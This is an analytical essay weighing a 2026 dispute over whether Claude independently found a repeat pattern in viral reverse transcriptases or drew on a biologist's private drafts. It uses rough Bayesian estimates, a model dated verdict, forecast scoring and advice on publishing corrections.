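The best evidence about human guidance comes from Anthropic. According to its announcement, the scientists' involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. According to its technical report, the search ran "without human intervention", but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei wrote that Claude had "mostly, though not entirely" found the system. So the announcement may be accurate about the search, but it understates what people contributed to the published result. Because Anthropic also published the fuller account, the understatement looks more like promotion than concealment.

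Mestre told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that Anthropic had given Claude a narrow problem and data that experts had already processed. He would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had used none of his work. This is partly a dispute about the meaning of "autonomous", which more evidence about what happened won't settle.

#### Did his work leak through training?

Mestre had kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He told the New York Times he worried that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

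This denial is more informative than a general assurance of good faith because records could prove it false. It would help to know exactly which models and data it covers, since Anthropic had announced in August 2025 that it would start training on the chats of consumers who allowed it. Mestre also told Anadolu that Claude could open parts of his team's Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions, and "user transcripts" may or may not include that material.

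The strongest evidence for a leak is Mestre's statement that the two groups found the same genes in the same viruses. But the repeats are really in the viruses, so two groups could find them independently, just as two honest maps of an island show the same coastline. Map-makers sometimes add a street that doesn't exist so that they can recognize copies of their maps. Similar evidence of copying here would be the word "jumbotron" in Claude's notes, or a mistake from Mestre's drafts.

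*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports that the session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while it examined the DNA directly. The paper, whose six authors all work for Anthropic, also traces this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence fits an independent discovery well, but a model that had learned about the system in training might have examined the same DNA and written similar notes.

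A rough calculation shows how much depends on the prior. Suppose that, before hearing about the match, someone gives a 2% probability to the idea that one user's unpublished notes steered the search. That is low because models mostly remember what appears many times in their training data. If the notes did steer it, a match was certain. If they didn't, there might still have been a 20% chance that the find would match the private work of some team that used Claude, since few people study these enzymes and many of them use chatbots. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5. Let Anthropic's denial be half as probable if there was a leak, for a ratio of 0.5:

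(2 : 98) × 5 × 0.5 = 5 : 98, or about 5%.

Starting from 10% instead gives 25 : 90, or about 22%.

#### Deliberate copying

Mestre has not alleged that Anthropic deliberately took his work. According to Recul, he says he can't demonstrate that it did, and finds it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction played a larger part than "autonomous discovery" implies.

Some coverage went further than Mestre did. Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, used the phrase "stolen scientific discovery" in its headline, *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), above an interview in which Mestre says he can't tell whether Claude drew on his unpublished research. Anadolu Ajansı, which published the original interview, described him only as sceptical of the "autonomous discovery" label in its headline, *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına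 şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*.

#### A model verdict

The latest reports date from mid-October 2026, a few days after Anthropic posted a preprint of its paper, and they leave the dispute open. A fair verdict might read:

This judgement uses evidence published up to 16 October 2026. Mestre's team very likely (about 90%) noticed the repeats before Claude did. Confidence is moderate, because outsiders haven't seen the team's dated files. People very likely (about 90%) contributed more to the published result than Anthropic's announcement suggested. Confidence is high, because Anthropic's technical report describes what they did. It is very unlikely (about 10%, with a reasonable range of 5% to 22%) that Mestre's unpublished work reached Claude through training and helped it find the repeats. Confidence is low, because this estimate rests on a rough prior and on Anthropic's word. The best rival explanation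 is that both groups found a real pattern by studying the same family of enzymes. There is almost no chance (about 1%) that anyone at Anthropic deliberately copied the work, since no public evidence points to it and Mestre doesn't allege it. A leak would be much more probable if Claude's session transcripts contained wording or errors from Mestre's drafts. It would be less probable if a Claude model trained before he shared his work repeated the search and also found the repeats.

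If the older model failed, that would be weaker evidence of a leak, because older models are also less capable.

Mestre has stopped using Claude despite Anthropic's denial, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This is sensible if the probability of a leak is 10%. Suppose switching to another chatbot is a loss of one unit for him, and losing credit for another discovery would be a loss of 20. He should then switch at any probability above about 5%, so his decision doesn't show that he thinks a leak probable. A newspaper that printed "Anthropic trained on a biologist's secret work" on the same evidence would be making a serious mistake.

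### Revising the judgement

The verdict above begins with a date so that readers can tell which evidence it is based on. Someone who reads it in 2028, after Mestre has published his files, will know that it was reached without them.

An analyst should also write down forecasts that follow from the judgement, because nobody may ever find out whether the judgement itself was right. If there is a 10% chance of a leak, and a one in three chance that proof of a leak would become public by the end of 2027, the chance of seeing proof by then is about 3%. If none appears, the probability of a leak should drop from 10% to about 7%. A forecast that Mestre's team will publish dated evidence of the repeats by the same date would test the first part of the verdict.

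Analysts can score forecasts like these. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurred and 0.81 if it didn't. An analyst can learn little from one result, but over fifty forecasts they can see whether the things they called 90% likely happened about 90% of the time.

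*Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, studied how forecasters revised their estimates in a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions about world events. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while the less accurate ones tended to repeat their first estimate or make rare, large changes. In a dispute about an AI company, this means moving a few percentage points when a new witness speaks or the company clarifies a denial. Decisive evidence warrants a larger change, so an analyst who finds the word "jumbotron" in Claude's transcripts should move much further than from 10% to 13%.

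When a published judgement turns out to be wrong, the correction should reach the people who saw the original. A newspaper that put an accusation in a headline should put the correction in a headline too, instead of adding a line under the old article, and someone who posted the accusation to 100,000 followers should post the correction to them. Likewise, if Mestre's files show that his team recorded the repeats first, Anthropic should say so in its announcement. The metadata of Anthropic's page show that someone changed it on 7 October, but not whether they fixed a typo or withdrew a claim. A dated note with the old wording, the new wording and the reason would make this clear.

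Even a prominent correction may not work if it retracts an explanation without offering another. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, describes experiments in which people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still explained the fire by the paint and gas. They did so less when the correction also offered another cause. Someone who has to retract "Anthropic stole a biologist's discovery" should therefore explain how two groups could have found the same repeats, if the evidence by then supports that explanation.

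An analyst should keep the old probabilities on record beside the new ones. If nearly all of their revisions over several years have favoured the companies, their first judgements were probably too harsh, and they should start the next case with a lower estimate.
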